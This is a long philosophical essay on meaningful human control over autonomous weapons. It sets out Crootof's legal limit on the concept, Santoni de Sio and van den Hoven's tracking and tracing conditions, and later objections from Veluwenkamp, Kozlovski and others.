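# Tracking and Tracing: A Philosophical Account of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

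## The demand for meaningful human control and Crootof's legal limit on its meaning

Meaningful human control is control that keeps people in charge of, and morally responsible for, what a weapon does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. By 2016 they broadly agreed that people had to keep control over the use of force, but disagreed about what that involved.

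*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances (the tracking condition), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and answers for what it does (the tracing condition). On this account, a human need not always approve each individual target, which is somewhat surprising because many campaigners for human control wanted that approval.

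### Autonomous weapons and the law of targeting

Some weapons already fit the definition. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down missiles and rockets arriving too fast for a person to respond to, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on, watch them and can switch them off, but nobody presses a button for each target. Armed forces have used them for decades without much protest.

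Writers on the subject usually describe the human's position in relation to a "loop". A human is in the loop if she approves each action, on the loop if she supervises and can veto, and off the loop if she can do neither once the weapon is launched. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) uses these positions to show how little states commit themselves to when they endorse meaningful human control. She imagines three states that could all sign the same declaration supporting the principle, even though one takes it to mean that a human approves every action, another takes it to mean that a human can veto, and the third thinks the original programming is control enough.

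Every attack in an armed conflict already has to satisfy the three rules of targeting law. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at lawful targets, such as combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids them to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. The rule of precaution requires them to take feasible steps to reduce that harm. These rules apply to rifles and autonomous weapons alike, so anyone who also wants to require meaningful human control needs to explain what it adds.

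### Three objections and the responsibility gap

The explanation comes from three ethical objections to autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the demand for control combines these objections.

One worry is that autonomous weapons will break the law of war. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that a weapon that hunts armed men has to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It also has to recognise that in many war zones men carry rifles as a matter of honour and are not fighting anyone, and that a tank it targets may be a decommissioned one in a playground.

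Another objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however good it is at making such decisions. The Holy See has taken this position in the Geneva debate. The International Committee of the Red Cross came close to it in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), where it thought that humanity might well insist that humans make decisions to kill "regardless of whether or not such systems are lawful".

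The remaining objection is that nobody will be answerable when things go wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm caused through an autonomous system for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the user answers for the results, and if it does not, the maker does. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because the machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted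 this, and no user chose it. There have always been accidents for which nobody is to blame, and societies bear the losses, but Matthias worries that learning machines produce a growing class of them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that we may not accept this in war, though we might for missed meetings. He imagines an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the system might choose wrongly, or if it has since learned things they never put into it. The commanding officer is not to blame either, because he did not choose the target, unlike the officers we blame for stray artillery shells. Holding the machine responsible would require that we could punish it, and punishment means little for a thing that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons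 to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but too little to bear the blame themselves. He thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that it would be wrong to deploy these weapons.

Sparrow's argument is narrower than his title suggests, since it concerns only machines that act on something like reasons of their own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery. The size of the responsibility gap for a given weapon therefore depends on how far its choices go beyond what its users could foresee. He also doubts that requiring human approval for each strike would solve the problem for long, because the pace of combat and the ease of jamming radio links push armed forces to remove the human from the decision.

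Better machines would resolve the first objection but not the second, and the third depends as much on the people around the machine as on the machine itself. A single phrase meant to address all three objections was likely to be both popular and unclear.

### How the phrase arose

The demand for meaningful human control came out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry judged that this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The British disarmament group Article 36 set the two statements side by side in April 2013. It observed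 in *Killer Robots* that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes nothing. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This required the people planning an attack to have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects, a human to start the attack by a positive action, and those planning it to be accountable for the outcome.

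The formula's last two words, "individual attacks", matter because control stops being meaningful when a weapon moves between attacks that each require a timely assessment of the target and context. As the group understood it, an individual attack may include several target objects. Crootof credits the phrase's influence to a briefing paper that Article 36 (2014) wrote for the first Geneva meeting of experts. By then, speakers had already begun to leave out "individual attacks". The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that this made it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over the functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack.

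Article 36 (2016) later explained that it had chosen the attack as the unit because the law of war requires commanders to make legal judgements about each attack. They must verify the objective, weigh the expected harm, and call the attack off if circumstances change. If a weapon roamed a wide area for days and its users described the whole operation as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover many strikes that nobody had assessed, some of which might have been unlawful if judged individually. The group feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack in this way until the legal judgement meant very little.

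### Four definitions

There is little dispute about the two extremes Crootof describes. At one, a well-trained, informed person monitors a weapon and approves everything it does. At the other, a poorly trained, uninformed person presses a button every time a red light goes on. The first person clearly has meaningful control, while the second is a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Both are in the loop and approve every action, so being in the loop cannot explain the difference.

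Crootof reviews four attempts to say what counts as meaningful human control. The most demanding comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that supports a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2014 it required that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to react to any change since the planning stage. The commander must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely accidental effects, and must have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

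Horowitz and Scharre ask for much less. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested for effective control, and its operators must be trained to exercise it. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range meets this standard even though everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, because she uses that information to make a judgement. On this view, a person's control at the moment of launch can be enough, whereas ICRAC requires it to last until impact.

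Article 36's position is somewhere between them. In 2016 it called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. It says that a weapon that operates for longer may need an off switch, because the information behind the original decision becomes outdated. Article 36 lists accountability separately, whereas Horowitz and Scharre expect it to follow once people make informed decisions.

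The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the conditions of use rather than the commander's state of mind. It mentions limits on the weapon's task, targets, and environment, and on the area and time in which it operates, as well as scope for oversight and the ability to deactivate it. Crootof reads this as a definition of meaningful human control, which slightly overstates it. The statement she quotes describes what effective control over existing weapons seems to depend on. It leaves open whether control during development and deployment could make up for having little or none while the weapon selects its targets.

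Crootof remarks that more detailed definitions do not end the disagreement. States that adopted the CNAS version would still argue about what counts as an informed decision or sufficient information.

### Crootof's floor

Crootof does not think this is a reason to drop the phrase. States find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and work out its content later. They all endorse the right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Weapons law has two such principles. One forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct only at lawful targets, and the other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both rule out extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful, the United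 States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. (UNIDIR had drawn a similar comparison two years before Crootof.) A prohibition on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could join these two principles, and states would give it content as they reviewed actual weapons.

Crootof holds that no reading of "meaningful human control" may weaken targeting law. The two often don't conflict, since an operator with more control is usually better placed to take precautions. But a strict reading can do harm. In Crootof's example, a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber flown by a human pilot. In many cases the munition is better for both sides, because it keeps the attacker's own people at a distance and its accuracy means it needs less force, which makes harm to bystanders less likely.

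ICRAC's conditions, by contrast, would give a commander a reason to send the bomber, with more danger to the crew and probably to the civilians below. A commander far from the target will rarely have full awareness of the area and may be unable to call the munition back, while a pilot on the scene can come closer to meeting both conditions. The conditions also rule out many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. Crootof borrows this point from Horowitz and Scharre, who observe that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be stopped in flight. Missile defences fail the conditions too, because they work by acting before anyone has time to deliberate. Crootof concludes that we should reject outright any definition that puts human control first when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

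The "floor" is targeting law, which limits how anyone may interpret the phrase "meaningful human control". It does not set a minimum amount of control, and in practice it works more like a ceiling on what a control requirement can demand. A state that regards the original programming as enough control does not violate it, as long as the state's attacks comply with the three rules.

### How far the argument reaches

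A strict control requirement conflicts with the rule on precautions, which directs commanders towards the less harmful of the means open to them, because it removes one of those means. It does not permit any unlawful strike, since a commander who may not use the munition must still respect proportionality when she sends the bomber, or else call off the attack. Crootof's objection is therefore strong where the strike would go ahead anyway with the worse weapon, and much weaker where the alternative is no strike. Her conclusion also goes further than the three rules do. They mainly protect civilians, so a state could accept more risk to its own soldiers for the sake of human control without breaking any of them.

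The example also assumes that the more autonomous weapon spares more people. This is often true of a precision-guided munition, but its target is chosen by the commander. Crootof says only that weapons that choose their own targets promise greater accuracy and may reduce the risks. Sparrow accepts that such weapons might be used ethically in narrow roles against particular sorts of targets, but in 2016 he thought their use against insurgents or infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, but whether a man with a rifle is taking part in the fighting is still partly a question about local politics, which can't be settled with better sensors. Crootof's premise therefore has to be checked for each weapon and setting.

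Her worry has nonetheless gained unexpected support from Heather Roff, who worked with Article 36 on the concept of meaningful human control. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Roff has since expressed concern that people prefer older and more harmful weapons simply because a human pushes the button.

People who object in principle to killing by machine will not accept that casualties settle the matter. Sparrow describes the argument that robots are acceptable if they do better than human soldiers as essentially consequentialist, meaning that it judges an act only by its results. He develops an alternative argument that using autonomous weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, even when killing that enemy is lawful. He acknowledges that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by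 which a commander kills, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of the dead. Sparrow still considers this enough to support a ban. The munition example does not address his objection, because in that example a human has picked the target.

A legal reply to Crootof may be more damaging, because it concerns the floor itself. The group Article 36 argues that targeting law is addressed to human beings. On its reading, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people, and the treaty requires them to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. A machine may carry out a process that resembles this judgement, but it does not apply the law. If that is right, targeting law already requires human judgement over attacks, and one cannot trade this requirement against the law's other protections. The group adds that existing law does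 not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on what autonomous weapons may do, so its argument does not establish ICRAC's conditions. It does mean that counting casualties is not enough to show that a reading of "meaningful human control" respects the floor.

Crootof's argument shows which definitions of meaningful human control to reject, but it does not explain what control is, and she did not intend it to. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who do not cite her, found that the debate as a whole lacked such an explanation. Policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, so they could not tell which regulations or design guidelines followed from it. The existing proposals contradicted one another. One writer held that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks preserved meaningful control, while others insisted that a human operator had to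 make a decision close in time to each attack. Without an account of control, it was hard to say who was right. The two philosophers looked for one in the literature on free will and moral responsibility, where people were debating what it takes for a person to control her own actions long before autonomous weapons existed.

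## Tracking: whether the system responds to human moral reasons

### Guidance control

People's actions have causes in their genes, upbringing and circumstances, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has such causes. Compatibilists think people can be, and incompatibilists think they can't. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, believe that people have a special power to escape causal influence. Others, called sceptics, believe that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever morally responsible.

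Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a theory on which someone can remain responsible for a decision after delegating it, but does not do so automatically. They therefore start from compatibilism, though they take no side in the wider debate about free will. A sceptic about free will sees no relevant difference between a commander's decision and a natural event, so she has no use for an account of who controls a weapon. A libertarian, who bases responsibility on a power that only humans have, may conclude that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision, although she could instead say that the commander freely chose to launch the machine. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume is too generous, because it counts an action as free if it comes from a person's own desires and nobody coerced her, which is also true of many things that people with severe mental disorders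 do.

They find it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that leads to it (the process by which she decides) responds to reasons and is her own. The tracing condition comes from the second requirement, ownership. A mechanism responds to reasons if it would recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and lead her to act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, the mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only move the person to act on them in some. This allows for people who know better, do wrong anyway, and are responsible for it.

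An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, fully agree that he ought to go out, and still stay indoors. He is not responsible in the ordinary way, because his phobia would keep him inside even if the reasons for going out were very strong. We consider what he would do in other situations to learn about the mechanism he actually has. This test does not require him to be able to bring those situations about.

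Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite philosophers of mind who think that human decision-making extends into tools and surroundings, and they treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. We can then ask whether the people and the weapon together would behave differently if there were good reason to, as we asked of the agoraphobic.

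### Nozick's conditions and the double test

To make this question more exact, the account borrows the idea of tracking from the theory of knowledge in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a belief can be justified and true by luck. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and go to the kitchen for coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC starts to show last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. You were right, and you had good grounds, but you did not know. On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

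1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

You fail the third condition because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. The fourth condition covers situations that differ slightly from the actual one but in which P is still true, so it is not redundant with the first two.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two counterfactual conditions, the third and fourth, to machines. A commander might rely on a system to detect whether children are near a target. The system tracks this fact when it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't.

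The second test is that a weapon must follow the moral reasons of the relevant people and act on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. If the figures near the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, they might be a lawful target, and the commander's reasons would be different. The system would have to detect both the new fact and its significance for her. The tracking condition requires a system to pass both tests "demonstrably and verifiably", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The system does not need a general capacity for moral understanding. It can also be probabilistic, but then somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

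### Wolves, huskies and an Exocet

A system can perform well and still fail to track human moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies. It relied on snow to do so, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow and the huskies did not.

This could easily go unnoticed. In an invented example, 100 test photographs show 50 wolves, 48 of them on snow, and 50 huskies, 2 of them on snow. A rule that labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow, and a husky otherwise, gets 48 wolves and 48 huskies right, so it scores 96 out of 100. But it mislabels both huskies on snow and both wolves off snow. If the same 100 animals were photographed in a place where snow covered everything, the rule would label them all wolves and score only 50.

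For this reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds". The variety matters because the rule would pass if we tested it only on a typical husky, which in these photographs is not on snow. A high score on test data therefore doesn't establish tracking unless the test includes cases where the property we care about is present without the features that usually accompany it, or those features are present without the property. On a battlefield an enemy may create such cases on purpose.

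"Tracking and Tracing" uses the Goalkeeper, a ship's defence system, as its military example. The paper reports that in the Falklands War a British Goalkeeper classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that kind of missile, although Argentina had fired this one. The paper cites no source and the history is doubtful, so it is safer to read the story as an illustration. The story shows how the two tests are connected. The commanders wanted to shoot down enemy missiles, and a system that could recognise only a missile's make could not respond to that reason.

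Whether a device tracks a fact can also depend on who is using it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high will serve a crew that knows about the error, but a new crew that hasn't been told will run out of fuel earlier than they expect. Replacing trained operators could thus take a weapon out of human control without any change to the weapon.

### Whose reasons, which reasons, and how much responsiveness

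The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may be those of programmers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of an operator or commander. A weapon could on some occasion not respond to its operator's reasons and still satisfy the condition by responding to those of someone else in the chain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think we have to decide whose reasons count case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the situation.

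They also accept that the word "relevant" makes the tracking condition open to moral disagreement. Two people who agree about everything a weapon does could still disagree about whether it meets the condition, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. Crootof's remark that states would keep arguing about the terms of any detailed definition applies here too.

How responsive a system must be depends on its task. A care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane that pedestrians never enter. This is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the husky example, because the snow rule would also work perfectly in a park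 where every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Someone therefore has to decide which situations the system must handle. A weapon's users have less power than road builders to prevent the other situations from arising.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort human reasons by how close they are to the system's action. A driver may steer right because she wants to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. Reasons close to the car's movement are proximal. Those further away in time, and usually more complex, are distal, with social norms and laws at the far end of the scale. The scale also sorts people, since drivers typically supply the proximal reasons and governments the distal ones. A reason's place on the scale depends only on its order relative to other reasons, so a vehicle on Mars that avoids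 a crater 14 minutes after someone on Earth decided to steer away is still responding to a proximal reason.

They apply the scale to the death of a Tesla driver in 2016, whose car, on autopilot, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. In one sense the driver had control, because the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to this more distal reason. Besides missing the lorry, it did not detect that he was not going to intervene, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

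An autonomous weapon carries out strikes that no operator specifically intended. If it tracks any reasons when it strikes, they are more distal ones, such as the commander's plan and targeting law. The scale helps identify the reasons involved, but not which should take priority.

### The commander who knowingly breaks the law

Suppose a commander has a weapon that cannot comply with targeting law. She knows this but deploys it anyway to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this case satisfies both tracking and tracing. The weapon does not respond to many important moral reasons, but it does respond to the commander's reasons, wrong as they are, and to the features of the environment that matter for her goals. The two philosophers regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. They also point out that this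 is a deliberate unlawful attack for which the commander is clearly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap.

The verdict is plausible but hard to reconcile with what they say elsewhere. They agree with critics that the robots of 2018 fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that targeting law requires. So the same weapon fails the condition when used by a commander who wants to obey the law, but meets it when used by one who doesn't care. The condition also concerns moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and a wish for advantage at the expense of civilians hardly seems to be one.

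### Veluwenkamp's objection

Much of this difficulty comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, which Veluwenkamp treats as a mental state, such as a belief and a desire together. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

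Veluwenkamp observes that later work on tracking, including that of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, describes reasons as intentions and plans, and so takes the condition to be about motivating reasons or something close to them. He thinks this is a mistake. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, but she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. Theories of guidance control like Fischer and Ravizza's deny that she has control for this reason, so they must be about normative reasons. If tracking gets its plausibility from these theories, it must be about normative reasons too.

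This seems right, but Veluwenkamp argues that it creates a new problem. His argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning this responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

So meaningful human control, understood in this way, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. An agent-neutral reason is one that anybody in the same circumstances would have. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral. Visiting someone else would then be just as good if it made them equally happy. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are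 agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the first premise with Sparrow's worry about deaths in war for which nobody is responsible. A weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties would follow an admirable goal, but when it killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from that goal whom to hold responsible. He supports the second premise by citing proponents of the account, such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who think that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it. The third premise holds because, if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator and the designer have the same reasons, so we cannot single anyone out by knowing which reasons the system tracks.

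Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit them to rejecting utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility for support. The third option, which he prefers, is to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that the system follow the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

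This argument weakens the 2018 account only slightly. The quotations supporting the second premise come from later papers about vehicles, and the 2018 account already had a separate condition for connecting a system to a responsible person. The third premise also depends on *all* reasons being agent-neutral. Targeting law, at least as Article 36 reads it, places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, which suggests that commanders have some reasons that other people lack. A consequentialist would reply that these duties matter only because of the good they do.

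Veluwenkamp does not discuss the unlawful commander, but his reading seems to reverse the verdict on her case. The presence of civilians is a reason against the attack whether or not she cares about them. Because the weapon does not respond to that reason, it fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. She is still responsible, because she understands the weapon and knows that she will have to answer for what it does. Campaigners would welcome this result, because a weapon that someone is using to commit a war crime would no longer count as "under meaningful human control". But the concept was supposed to connect control with responsibility, and on this reading a person can be fully responsible for what a weapon does without having meaningful control over it.

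One could try to keep the original verdict by applying the test to the commander and the weapon together. An ordinary murderer has guidance control because he could have responded to the reasons against killing, even though he didn't. The commander likewise knew the reasons against launching and could have refrained. This explains well why she is to blame, but by the same reasoning almost any weapon, however crude, would pass the tracking test in the hands of a sane commander. The combined mechanism may also be unable to respond to civilians at all after the launch. It seems better to accept that tracking fails here and that her responsibility has another source.

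### Reasons that do not settle what to do

Even if a system should track normative reasons, these may not favour one action over the others. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses cases in which neither of two options is better, but they aren't equally good either. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, it would be reasonable to toss a coin, but few people would think that a sensible way to decide. Such options often have no common unit of measurement, although this alone doesn't make a choice impossible. We have no unit of justice either, but we can still say that rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than a fair quota.

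This is a problem for tracking because, as Kozlovski understands the condition, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them, and act on the result. He gives the example of soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions. Officers have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions, and several responses may be defensible in a given case. Kozlovski finds the idea of a program giving each consideration a precise weight and calculating the best response absurd, because more information or computing power would not reveal a best response where there isn't one. Proportionality in targeting law seems similar, since it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Between the clear cases, the reasons may not settle whether an attack is excessive.

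Veluwenkamp's proposal doesn't help in these cases, because the normative reasons themselves don't settle the choice. Kozlovski also doubts that a system should always ignore motivating reasons. If a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, his reason for the trip is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse.

His criticism of the proximity scale is less convincing. He reports that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest cars should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. He objects that giving each reason a proximity value requires a unit of measurement that may not exist. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of the reasons matters, and their rule requires nothing more. The rule does not settle which reason to follow when two are about equally distal,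 as justice and reconciliation may be after a mutiny, so a smaller version of the problem remains.

Kozlovski describes two ways to choose in such cases. One is to adopt a sharper version of the standard, somewhat arbitrarily, and apply it. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can give themselves a new reason for an option by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either would work within meaningful human control. A programmer could build a sharper standard into a weapon in advance, but Chang's kind of commitment seems to need a person to make it.

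The problem also affects tracing when people act on a machine's recommendation. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, and cites A's age. If the reasons did not settle the matter, other facts favoured B, and the doctor cannot justify the choice without knowing what trade-off the system made. Kozlovski thinks citing A's age may be enough to hold her accountable, because it can show that the decision didn't rest on a clearly bad reason, but not enough for her to answer for choosing A over B. The choice also doesn't express her own values if she merely accepted it, and she may be reluctant to challenge a recommendation that is one of several reasonable options. Designers could have the system make no recommendation in these cases, but it would not be much use if such cases are common.

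Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply to Veluwenkamp and cite Kozlovski's paper on the difficulties of the two conditions. They discuss AI agents that take many small actions without anyone reviewing each one, such as an assistant that handles a researcher's correspondence. The researcher sets an agenda in advance of purposes, limits, values and conditions for handing a decision back to her. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. They argue that the reasons in the agenda are agent-relative because they apply to her through her roles, for example as a supervisor of particular students, so tracking can help identify her as responsible even if the moral basis of these reasons is ultimately agent-neutral. They accept that the account therefore covers only cases where someone has such a role.

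Military command is a plausible case, since commanders have defined roles with duties. But if the underlying reasons are agent-neutral, the researcher is singled out by holding the role and having set the agenda, and tracing could establish that without tracking. When reasons don't settle what to do, Baum and colleagues expect reasonable people to write different agendas for similar tasks, and they want each agenda to be open to challenge and revision. This makes a human choice between the reasons visible, though it doesn't make the reasons more decisive. Their approach also relies on learning from mistakes. An assistant that declines too many meetings with students can do better the following week, but if a weapon strikes the wrong people, they are already dead by the time anyone inspects the record.

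## Tracing: whether some person understands the system and answers for it

### Ownership

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism behind an action be the agent's own. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's, so we do not hold him responsible for his actions.

Fischer and Ravizza think a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may blame or praise her for this, and she has to base both beliefs on her evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone settling an important matter by tossing a coin. She chose the method knowing it was random, so she can't blame the coin. A person can therefore own a way of deciding without controlling each result. This makes ownership a promising idea for anyone who wants to delegate decisions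 to a machine and still answer for them.

### From the drunk driver to the pilot

To apply ownership to weapons, the 2018 account combines it with tracing, which most theories of responsibility use. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may have been unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. According to Fischer and Tognazzini's *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), tracing responsibility to the driver's earlier choice requires that he had control over whether he got drunk and was in a position to know that he might well hit someone as a result.

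This example involves one person and an ordinary car. An autonomous weapon has designers, programmers, trainers and commanders, and its software makes some of the choices, so the account has to trace responsibility from one person to another and through machines.

Van den Hoven had already discussed a similar case. Modern aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them out of danger and coordinate with other aircraft nearby. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, but they can override it, and sometimes they should, for example when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding his. Suppose the system doesn't let a pilot do what he should, and he can no longer prevent a collision. He still had a duty to check beforehand, or to have someone check for him, whether the system would let him meet his obligations. If he could have checked and did not,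 his responsibility for the crash can be traced to that omission.

A pilot who does check still relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he can't verify. If one of them failed to make sure he could do his job, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Because the pilot has a duty to check, designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can find out what they need to know without undue difficulty. A manufacturer that hid a weapon's failure rate from its buyers would violate this duty.

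### The condition and the case of split knowledge

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may lead to.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justly hold her to account for what the system does, given her role.

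The same person has to both understand the system and answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overrate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it. The necessary understanding is divided between the two groups and no individual has all of it, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control and there is a responsibility gap.

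The phrase "in a position to understand" can be read in two ways. Read literally, it requires only the ability to understand. The programmers could presumably work out that people might blame them, so they meet both requirements and the weapon passes. But when the two philosophers discuss the case, they treat the second requirement as met only if someone is actually aware that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to her. This stricter reading seems better, because a programmer who has never considered that she might be answerable has no additional reason to be careful.

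Something similar already happens with cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance functions in their own cars.

### Saxon's six questions

The first requirement asks a lot of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

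1. How do its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons operated by people, and might civilians be in the area?
2. Can it comply with the law of war in this particular place?
3. Might the mission or the conditions call for closer human supervision?
4. Could she or her staff switch it off immediately?
5. Could the enemy tamper with its software or take it over?
6. How well have its operators or monitors, if there are any, learned the technology, the operation and the law?

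A general can look up a weapon's range. The second question is much harder, because answering it comes close to determining whether the weapon satisfies the tracking condition in the current situation, and even its developers may not know that. The fifth depends on abilities that the enemy will try to hide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that we can't assume commanders will manage all this just because official procedures tell them to. The speed of these weapons is also a military advantage, which may tempt armed forces to settle for less human judgement. A general can divide the questions among her staff, but then the knowledge is split again unless someone puts the answers together.

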